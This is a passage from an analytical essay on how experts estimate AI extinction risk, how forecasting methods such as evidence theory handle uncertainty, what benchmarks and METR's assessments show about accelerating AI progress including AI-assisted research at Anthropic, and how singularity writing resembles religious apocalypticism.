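The often-cited figure of 10% refers to different outcomes and time periods, so its recurrence is not evidence of a consensus. AI Impacts' median of 10% has no deadline and includes outcomes in which humanity survives but is disempowered. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance of extinction within a decade was greater than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites his figure and two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without a time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

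Another 10% estimate comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 people, most of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. They rated risks anonymously over several rounds and saw one another's reasoning between rounds. IDM reports in *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* that they judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe here could be a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a large enough wave of fraud would qualify even without superintelligence.

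Chatbots now give this answer too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question. Their agreement adds little independent evidence, since such models learn from text written by people, including text about these surveys.

The wording of a question can change the answer enormously. titotal's blog post *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* quotes an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute with 912 college graduates. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median chance of human extinction by 2100 of 5%. In a follow-up, the institute gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, before asking people to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower, so at least one of the medians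 must be very wrong, and perhaps both are. Percentages may push people towards whole numbers above 1, and the lightning example may push them towards lottery odds.

AI specialists' forecasts can also be inconsistent. In AI Impacts' survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but for the automation of all occupations the equivalent date was 2098. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts does not know why it is so large. The same respondents can look like believers or sceptics if only one of the dates is quoted.

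Survey results also depend on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' risk question. Before the event, the median answer was around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. People who choose to attend such an event are presumably more worried about extinction than those who don't. Self-selection may also affect a survey that nine out of ten researchers ignore. AI Impacts found in 2023 that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates, which is reassuring but doesn't show whether those who didn't reply hold different views. It also thinks its latest sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less.

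Researchers who give a high estimate of the risk don't necessarily consider it the most urgent. In AI Impacts' survey, 83% thought the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Someone can, without contradiction, think that AI has a 10% chance of ending human control and still worry more about deepfakes if she considers them certain and near.

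### A tournament that changed few minds

If experts disagree because they have not heard one another's arguments, a long debate should reduce their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Eighty experts on various risks and 89 superforecasters spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other, and the institute offered money for successful persuasion.

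The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction caused by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. The institute reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

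It then ran a smaller study with a sceptical group and a concerned group. The gap was even larger, with the sceptics at about 0.1% and the concerned group at about 25%. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, describes the reasons they gave. The concerned group was persuaded by the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction. The sceptics replied that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

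That last difference explains why months of discussion achieved so little. A new argument with seven steps may move someone who trusts such arguments, but a sceptic will see seven places where it could go wrong. Both attitudes can mislead. As titotal recalls, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination in 2015. He assumed that Trump had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each, which gives about 1.6%. But the stages were connected, so a candidate strong enough to survive the first few was likely to survive the rest. Treating connected steps as independent would also make a long chain of events leading to an AI catastrophe look too unlikely, while overlooking a step would make it look too likely.

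### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to governments using such estimates, though not to forecasting as research. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify the restriction to them, and they see only three ways to justify a probability.

A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar past cases, known as a reference class, as insurers do. For human extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of one. A forecaster can also calculate the risk from a theory, which works fairly well for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small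 impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government.

The remaining basis for a probability is the forecaster's own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that her past accuracy could not show whether she exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case she reports 1%, even if the truth is one in a million. The events they forecast have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. On a standard scoring rule, the first forecaster would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better than the second. On the Brier score, another common rule, she would need about a trillion.

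So many forecasts are needed because the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly, while luck affects their scores on every event. If the exaggerating forecaster's lowest estimate is ε, the number needed under the first rule grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million when ε is 0.01.

This example proves less than it seems to, because the two forecasters answer different sets of questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out. By a rough calculation, telling them apart would then take about a hundred thousand questions, of which only about a thousand would concern events with a true probability below 1%. Gross exaggeration would show up with even fewer questions. If someone assigns 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million, their forecasts imply that about three will happen, but almost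 certainly none will. A tournament of rare events could therefore expose habitual alarmists. It would still not show that skill at predicting, say, dam failures carries over to superintelligence, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's first objection.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The scoring rule adds a subtler bias. Suppose a forecaster is torn equally between 1% and one in a million. To get the best expected score, she should report the average, about 0.5%, although she sees a 50% chance that the right figure is 5,000 times smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they set these aside because it is advocates of restrictions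 who rely on high numbers.

Defenders of forecasting answer that a policymaker who refuses numbers will still use a vaguer estimate. "Negligible" and "very unlikely" are estimates too, and people interpret them very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar judgment when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, a claim that is hard to assess without knowing how large the increase would be and what it is compared with.

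The defenders also point out that forecasts can help with events that have few precedents. On 15 December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukrainian territory before 2023. By 11 February they gave it 70%, although some commentators were still confidently predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good argument for forecasting in general, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts about geopolitics. Wars are common, evidence about this one arrived daily, and the outcome was clear within weeks.

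Probability estimates can also be useful without being accurate, because they help people work out in advance which events should change their minds, and by how much. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of human extinction caused by AI at one in a million, and the chance that AI will help hackers shut down a national power grid at 1%. If that attack happens, she can consistently raise her estimate of extinction by a factor of up to 100, to one in ten thousand. Someone who started at 10% and thought the attack 80% likely can raise theirs to 12.5% at most. A minister could find this useful without believing either person's estimates.

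Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively for the narrower claim that nobody should justify a costly law simply by quoting a median forecast. This does not show that the risk is small, because its size does not depend on how well anyone estimates it.

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn proposes keeping numerical forecasts but asking for more than one number. His method comes from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics that treats randomness and ignorance separately. He explains it with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank.

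Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two without. Going only by those three, you might put the chance of a star on the next roll at 1/3. Of all six faces, only one is known to have a star, so the evidence for a star is 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. At most four faces could have a star, since two are known not to, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The difference between Belief and Plausibility is 3/6 because you have not seen three of the faces.

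For an AI catastrophe, Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I]. C is her certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N her certainty that it won't, and I her ignorance, and the three add up to 1. Then:

- Belief = C
- Plausibility = 1 − N
- Probability = C / (C + N)

Suppose two experts both give a P(doom) of 25%. The first has the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0], so her probability is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75) = 0.25. The second has [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], so his is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.003) = 0.25. But the first expert claims to know everything relevant, and her Belief and Plausibility are both 0.25. The second has almost no evidence either way, so his Belief is 0.001 and his Plausibility is 0.997. A government might ask the first expert how to reduce a risk she understands, while the second expert's answer is mainly a reason to fund research.

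The sceptical and concerned groups may therefore disagree less about the evidence for a catastrophe than about its probability. Lohn shows that the triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] give probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, although Belief is 0.0005 in both. If the groups held these triplets, they would differ only over how strong the evidence against a catastrophe is and how much remains unknown. This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the groups for triplets, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons point to different levels of Belief.

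The method also gives the agnostic a way to answer. Someone with no evidence has the triplet [0, 0, 1], which means a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 1. The formula for her probability then gives 0/0, which is undefined. This result matches the position of an agnostic who refuses to name a figure.

Combining several experts' views is harder. In one of Lohn's examples, expert A is 15% certain of catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain, and neither admits any ignorance. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The first step is to multiply each number in A's triplet by each number in B's.

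| | B: catastrophe (0.2) | B: no catastrophe (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| **A: catastrophe (0.15)** | 0.03, agreement | 0.12, conflict |
| **A: no catastrophe (0.85)** | 0.17, conflict | 0.68, agreement |

The conflict is 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so the combined Belief in catastrophe is 0.03 / (1 − 0.29), or about 0.042. With no ignorance left, the Plausibility is also 0.042. Yager's rule instead treats the conflict as ignorance, so the combined triplet is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

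The experts' estimates of 15% and 20% combine to about 4% because both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, and each expert has much more evidence against catastrophe than for it. Together they therefore make a stronger case against it than either does alone. If A and B had instead assigned the remaining 85% and 80% to ignorance, the combined Belief would be 0.32 and the Plausibility 1. The same pair of numbers can therefore lead to a Belief of 3% or 32%, depending on what the experts meant by the remainder.

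AI researchers are hardly independent, since they read the same papers and follow the same news. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging, for such cases. With the original triplets, it gives about 17%, which is between the two experts' own figures. Dempster's rule gave 4%.

Lohn concedes that the various rules can produce strange and conflicting results, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable". Experts have had less practice with them than with probabilities. Another problem is that his formula for probability ignores I. Another common convention splits I equally between the two outcomes, which would change the second expert's probability from 0.25 to 0.499. Any claim that nobody has investigated also has a high Plausibility. A high Plausibility can justify looking into a danger, but deciding how much to spend on which danger needs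 a separate rule.

### The record of dated predictions

If experts had a good record of predicting AI, we might trust them even without knowing their methods. Müller and Bostrom, citing a study by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and a co-author, warn that predictions about AI are often inaccurate and tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", no matter when they are made. That pattern would seriously undermine the forecasts, since 25 years is soon enough to be exciting but far enough off that few forecasters will have to answer for being wrong.

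But surveys of experts do not show this pattern. The table shows the year by which the typical respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of existing. Müller and Bostrom define it as machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human, which is easier to meet than AI Impacts' requirement that machines do every task better and more cheaply than humans.

| Answers collected | Survey | Year for a 50% chance | Years ahead |
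|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | 2040 | about 27 |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | AI Impacts | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | AI Impacts | 2042 | 18 |

In AI Impacts' surveys, the forecast date has moved closer every time, with most of the change between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. If researchers had already allowed for the progress they expected, their dates should have moved later about as often as earlier. The steady shift earlier suggests that AI advanced faster than they had expected, though fashion may have played a part. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that takes AI risk very seriously, found that five types of experts had all shortened their estimates. It still concluded that none of the forecasts was reliable enough to rule in or rule out AGI arriving soon.

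The failed promises of the past came more from prominent individuals than from the profession as a whole, whose members were often cautious. Müller and Bostrom mention a poll by the AI researcher Donald Michie, published in 1973, in which only about 18% of 67 computer scientists in Britain and America expected computers with adult human intelligence within twenty years. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of those who voted thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would.

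Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 is one such failure. Kurzweil's forecast that supercomputers would match the human brain by 2010 is harder to check, because it depends on how much computing the brain does, which was already in dispute at the workshop Vinge described. His prediction that people will upload their minds by 2030 will be much easier to check. The heads of AI companies often give dates near enough to test. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Elon Musk expected AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Four months after that date, the median expert on the institute's panel still put AGI, if it comes, in 2050. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and that deadline has not yet passed.

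Recent results have mostly counted against forecasters who expected slow AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and experts in the field 8.6%. In spring 2026 the institute asked its panel to forecast the length of software task that the best AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

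One surprise at 2.3% proves little, since events with that probability should happen about once in 43 tries. It does weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who trusts these estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters' lower figures to those of the AI experts, because the AI experts were less wrong about the Olympiad. But that question was about how fast AI would improve, and extinction also depends on what the machines do and how people respond. A forecaster who underestimated progress in mathematics has reason to expect AGI sooner, but has learned much less about whether a machine cleverer than its makers would harm them.

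## Measurements of AI progress

Eden divided the singularity into acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, and by late 2026 researchers had measured something relevant to each. AI systems are improving faster than they did before 2024. They excel at some narrow tasks and do badly at others. It is much harder to tell whether a break in history has begun, but one AI company now seems to be improving its systems about twice as fast as it used to, and AI is probably the main cause.

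### Acceleration

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing AI systems. Most are useful for only a few years, because at first every system fails and in the end every good one gets nearly full marks. The research institute Epoch AI therefore combines the scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It works rather like a chess rating. Each system has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D, and the expected score follows a curve of this form:

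score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The constant a sets the steepness of the curve. On a benchmark with D = 150 and a = 0.2, a system at 140 should score about 12%, one at 150 should score 50% and one at 170 about 98%. Above 170, better systems score barely higher, so the index has to rely on harder benchmarks.

According to Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, the best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Epoch fixes the scale's zero point and unit arbitrarily, by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

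Epoch AI found that the pace of AI progress rose by 90% in April 2024. A separate Epoch AI analysis estimated that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, have gained 14 points a year since the first ones appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures of capability by fitting several curves to past data and checking how well each predicted data not used in the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures.

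So far this is a change from one straight line to a steeper one, whereas Good's argument implies a curve that keeps getting steeper. The latest scores may fit such a curve. The index gained 24 points in the fifteen months from GPT-5 in August 2025 to the November 2026 record, or about 19 a year. But that rate depends heavily on a jump in November from one new system, which isn't enough to establish a trend.

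METR measures progress by how long tasks take people, which is easier to picture. It pays skilled professionals to do most of its hundred or so software tasks and records their times. It then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the length of the task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the system takes, since it usually finishes several times faster than a person.

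The horizon was about two seconds in 2019 and about 17 hours by April 2026. Since 2023 it has doubled roughly every 129 days, or grown about sevenfold a year. METR's older estimate was one doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, estimated recent growth at an even higher rate, about tenfold a year, but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027 because companies could not keep rapidly expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) once it took up a sizable part of their computing budgets.

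METR's test cannot show whether that slowdown has begun. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reported on 6 October that METR had logged no update since 8 May.

The 80% horizon of 3.1 hours that METR reported in May is a better guide than 17 hours for anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it. Even a reliable horizon of 17 hours would not mean that a system could replace an employee for two days. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear goal that a program can check. The people METR timed were also new to the work, as a freelance contractor would be, so an employee who knows the project might need much less time. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

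### Superintelligence

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superiority in virtually all domains, so a perfect score on one test cannot establish it. High scores do show that machines can match or surpass most people at particular kinds of reasoning. Examples include the gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad and results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems, where the best score has risen from 18% to 98.5%. On four benchmarks of practical computer work, including web navigation and cybersecurity, the best systems scored between 1% and 20% in 2024 and now score between 66% and 93%.

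Those scores are a poor guide to how useful the systems are. In SWE-bench Verified, an AI system tries to repair real software faults, and automatic tests check each repair. The best score has risen from 31% to above 80%. But according to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the repairs by recent AI agents that pass the tests. If the same share applied to the best systems, a score of 80% would mean about 40% of repairs were usable. METR adds that agents might do better if they received human feedback, as a new employee would.

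Trials with working programmers are more direct. In early 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they used AI. METR (2026) later estimated that AI made some of the same developers 18% faster and new recruits 4% faster, though both confidence intervals include no effect. The true gain could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment. In a separate survey by METR (2026), participants reported a median speedup of three times, but said AI had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2.

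AI systems are also weak at learning from experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test of whether they improve at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly, and they struggled to do so. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superiority in virtually all domains. People become competent at unfamiliar jobs by doing them, so a mind that could not do the same would not meet that definition, however well it scored in mathematics. The result dates from July 2026, so newer systems may already do better.

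### AI that works on AI

A discontinuity would be obvious only afterwards, but an early sign might be machines taking over the design of machines, which is how Good's intelligence explosion begins. In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how far this had gone. It divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rated each month how much of each its model, Claude, did, from no AI to full automation. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request and a person then approves the result.

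By this measure, the share of work that Claude led rose from 1% in March 2026 to 12% in May and 26% in August. None of the work was fully automated. Anthropic reported these figures itself and used Claude to make the ratings. Claude's ratings exactly matched those of Anthropic's staff 59% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time, so the levels are evidently hard to apply.

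A company can hand a quarter of its work to AI without moving much faster if the remaining three-quarters limits its speed. A report that Anthropic published in August described the gain in research speed as considerable but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report was more hesitant. Its central estimate was just below twofold, and it described an overall gain of more than twofold as plausible.

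METR then made its own assessment, working with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees from 12 August to 29 October. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, the annual gain of its models rose from about 15 points to about 29. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) report how much the estimate varies.

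| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |
| Anthropic's models on Anthropic's index (METR) | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same trend with other companies' models added (Lorica) | 1.4 times |
| METR's alternative ways of analysing the benchmarks (Lorica) | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Anthropic's own estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model (Infobae) | 1.7 times, self-reported |

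The figure of 1.4 could be closer to the true value if Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025 and has since been catching up, but it could be too low if those competitors had tuned their earlier models to the benchmarks. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power a company uses to train its models did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, mainly by assisting human researchers.

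Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to say exactly how much. METR's finding is stronger than the company's own claims because METR had an independent view of the data. METR had also criticised Anthropic before, saying in May that an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

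The most alarmed reading comes from a METR employee who did not work on the assessment and was giving her own opinion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger boost to the researchers themselves. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Overall progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If only software is improving faster, it must improve about two to three times as fast to double the total.
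2. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to become about four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the boost needed today to perhaps tenfold.

It would be as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside. In informal polls, Anthropic staff told METR that they felt about twelve times as productive, which seems to fit, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. The second step is also sensitive to the weight assumed for labour. If that weight were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the range of four to nine would fall to about three to five.

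Cotra's calculation also supports the sceptics' case. If researchers have become ten times as productive but progress has only doubled, something other than labour is limiting progress. In her model, the limit is the supply of computing power for experiments, a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes. Doubling software progress again would take another fourfold rise in labour, even if new ideas did not become harder to find. Cotra expects AI to provide such rises quickly, and warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

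That extrapolation assumes each gain speeds up the next. The same data fit a single jump to a faster but steady pace. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could suggest one big step in an otherwise unchanged pace, though he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. According to Globaia, the AI Futures Project's model projects two years' worth of ordinary progress in 2027 if the present pace holds, and four to five if each gain speeds up the next. It is not yet possible to tell from METR's report which of these cases is right.

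In July, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the report's four authors, had discussed the theory behind this in "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement". They asked whether the feedback from AI to AI research could become strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without further help. A doubled pace does not answer that, because the feedback can speed research up considerably and still be too weak to sustain the acceleration once ideas get harder to find. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and it has little confidence in this finding.

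### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the best-known sceptical reading of fast progress in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", which compares AI with electricity. They argue that an invention changes the economy only after people have turned it into products and organisations have rearranged their work around those products, which can take decades. On this view, benchmark scores can rise steeply while the way people live changes slowly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take the prospect of superintelligence seriously, but in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) they also acknowledge that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before anyone can use them.

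There is some evidence that adoption is slow. According to Globaia, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the use of AI agents was still in single digits across most business functions. People who expect fast change can point to revenue. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. However, customers may be paying for experiments that they later abandon.

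The thesis is less convincing when applied to AI research itself. An intelligence explosion could begin inside a few companies that build AI and are keen to use it, before hospitals or ministries adopt anything. Anthropic reports that within a year, AI went from mostly assisting with the company's research and development work to collaborating on or leading more than 90% of it. Power plants and chip factories still take years to build, and slow adoption elsewhere could delay the effects on everybody else. But slow adoption gives much less reason to think that the systems themselves will improve slowly.

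Other sceptics doubt the capability as well as its spread. *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, by Newport, compares the debate to a conference talk on fences for cloned tyrannosaurs by a speaker who never explains how anyone would clone one. Newport wrote that nobody had any idea how to make AI systems powerful enough to build cutting-edge computer systems on their own. Anthropic had not fully automated any part of this work, so the words "on their own" still hold, but AI now does so much of it that the comparison with dinosaurs is strained. A safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about language models replied below the article that people should certainly be giving talks on fences if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a tyrannosaur.

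### What an agnostic of 2015 would revise

In 2015, an agnostic could reasonably say that nobody knew how to begin building a machine with broad intellectual abilities, and that AI might make no significant advance for decades. Both claims are now untenable, because learning systems do mathematics, write software and answer questions in most fields, and they improved faster after 2024 than before. Agnostics who doubted that machines would ever contribute much to designing other machines would have to revise that view too, although the best evidence comes from one company and the public can see only part of it. Agnostics should now expect AGI sooner than they did in 2015, and take seriously the possibility that it arrives within a few years.

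The agnostic need not conclude that superintelligence is coming. No measurement shows how far beyond human ability AI could improve, and METR declines to fit a curve that levels off because small differences in the early data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. If her agnosticism was about probability, she can now forecast next year's benchmark scores from past ones, but there is still no such record for superintelligence.

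Some results would give her reason to change her mind further. If METR found in 2027 that Anthropic's pace had doubled again without a matching rise in computing power, a single jump would be a much less convincing explanation. If the pace stayed where it is while Claude led more and more of the work, she would have evidence that something other than labour limits the research. Similar measurements at other companies would show whether Anthropic is typical.

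## Singularity writing compared with religious texts

METR and Epoch AI cannot measure some of what singularity writers promise. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that people would copy their minds into machines ("uploading"), live for ever as software, and bring back the dead. In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) compared these promises with early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism, the expectation that a transformed world will soon replace the corrupt present one. He found three elements in both: alienation in this world, the desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live in it.

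### The three elements, passage by passage

The table gives one ancient and one modern passage for each element. Most of the modern passages come from *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010).

| Element | Ancient text | Moravec or Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Alienation | 1 Enoch: the faithful "hoped to be the head and have become the tail" | Moravec, *Mind Children* (1988): the worst aspect of death is the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" |
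| A heavenly new world | Revelation: a new heaven and a new earth | Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005): the universe's "dumb" matter becomes "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence" |
| Transformed bodies | Paul, 1 Corinthians: the dead rise with a spiritual body | Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999): in a virtual environment, "a virtual body will do just fine" |

The speakers in 1 Enoch complain of injustice, saying that sinners have devoured them and laid a yoke on them. Moravec complains that brains learn slowly and that what they know disappears when they die, but nobody has wronged him. Geraci, in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, an excerpt from a later book, makes this difference look smaller by noting that the form of the crisis varied even in antiquity and that death was the most visible sign of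 evil's reign. Still, if "alienation" covers both life under a foreign empire and annoyance at a poor memory, it applies to almost anyone who resents growing old.

The new world is a closer match. Moravec imagines machines spreading through space and turning physical activity into thought, a process he calls the Mind Fire. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, point out that the order of events is also similar. In Revelation, Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before the old world ends and the New Jerusalem appears. Moravec likewise expects machines to provide everyone with a comfortable life on earth, and biological life to end only later. This two-stage sequence is more specific than the hope of a better world, so the similarity is harder to attribute to chance.

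The two stories differ in how the new world comes about. Ancient believers thought that evil was winning and that God would soon step in to reverse history's course. Kurzweil thinks history has been going the right way all along and is speeding up. He relies on evolution to bring about the new world, and in his view evolution now continues through technology.

The parallel is loosest for transformed bodies. Geraci himself says that most ancient believers objected only to people's present, sinful bodies and expected better ones. Moravec hopes for nearly the opposite, with minds living in robots for a while and eventually doing without bodies. Kurzweil is closer to Paul, because he predicts that people will keep bodies of a sort and change their shape at will. Geraci also names authors who fit the pattern only in part. The engineer Kevin Warwick wants to add computers to the brain and keep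 the body, and the AI author David Levy doesn't say precisely what will happen to people.

Uploading has a further difficulty that the ancient texts can avoid. Moravec and Kurzweil believe that a person is a pattern in the brain, and that a good enough replica is therefore as good as the original. Suppose engineers scan Anna's brain and start two copies. The copies have an equal claim to be Anna, but they are two people, so they can't both be her. If the engineers start only one, that copy is exactly as it would have been if they had started two, so it seems odd that it should be Anna just because there is no second copy.

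Some defenders agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that strict identity doesn't matter as long as somebody carries on Anna's memories and character. Others would replace her brain a little at a time, so that no copy ever takes over from an original. Christians face a similar puzzle about resurrection, but they can trust God to make sure the right person wakes up. Kurzweil, who has talked of using technology to bring back his dead father, has no such guarantee, so his hope of survival looks more like faith than his forecasts of computing power do. Superintelligence could exist even if nobody ever survived a scan.

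### Texts of hope and texts of doom

Geraci based his scheme on writers who look forward to the change, but many who write about superintelligence today dread it, as Vinge and Bostrom did. Geraci says that most Hollywood films people call apocalyptic are really "eschatological", because they show the end of the world but not the better world that believers expect afterwards. By the same standard, an essay predicting that machines will kill everyone is not apocalyptic, because it includes neither a heavenly world nor transformed bodies, though it may describe an imminent end and a superhuman power.

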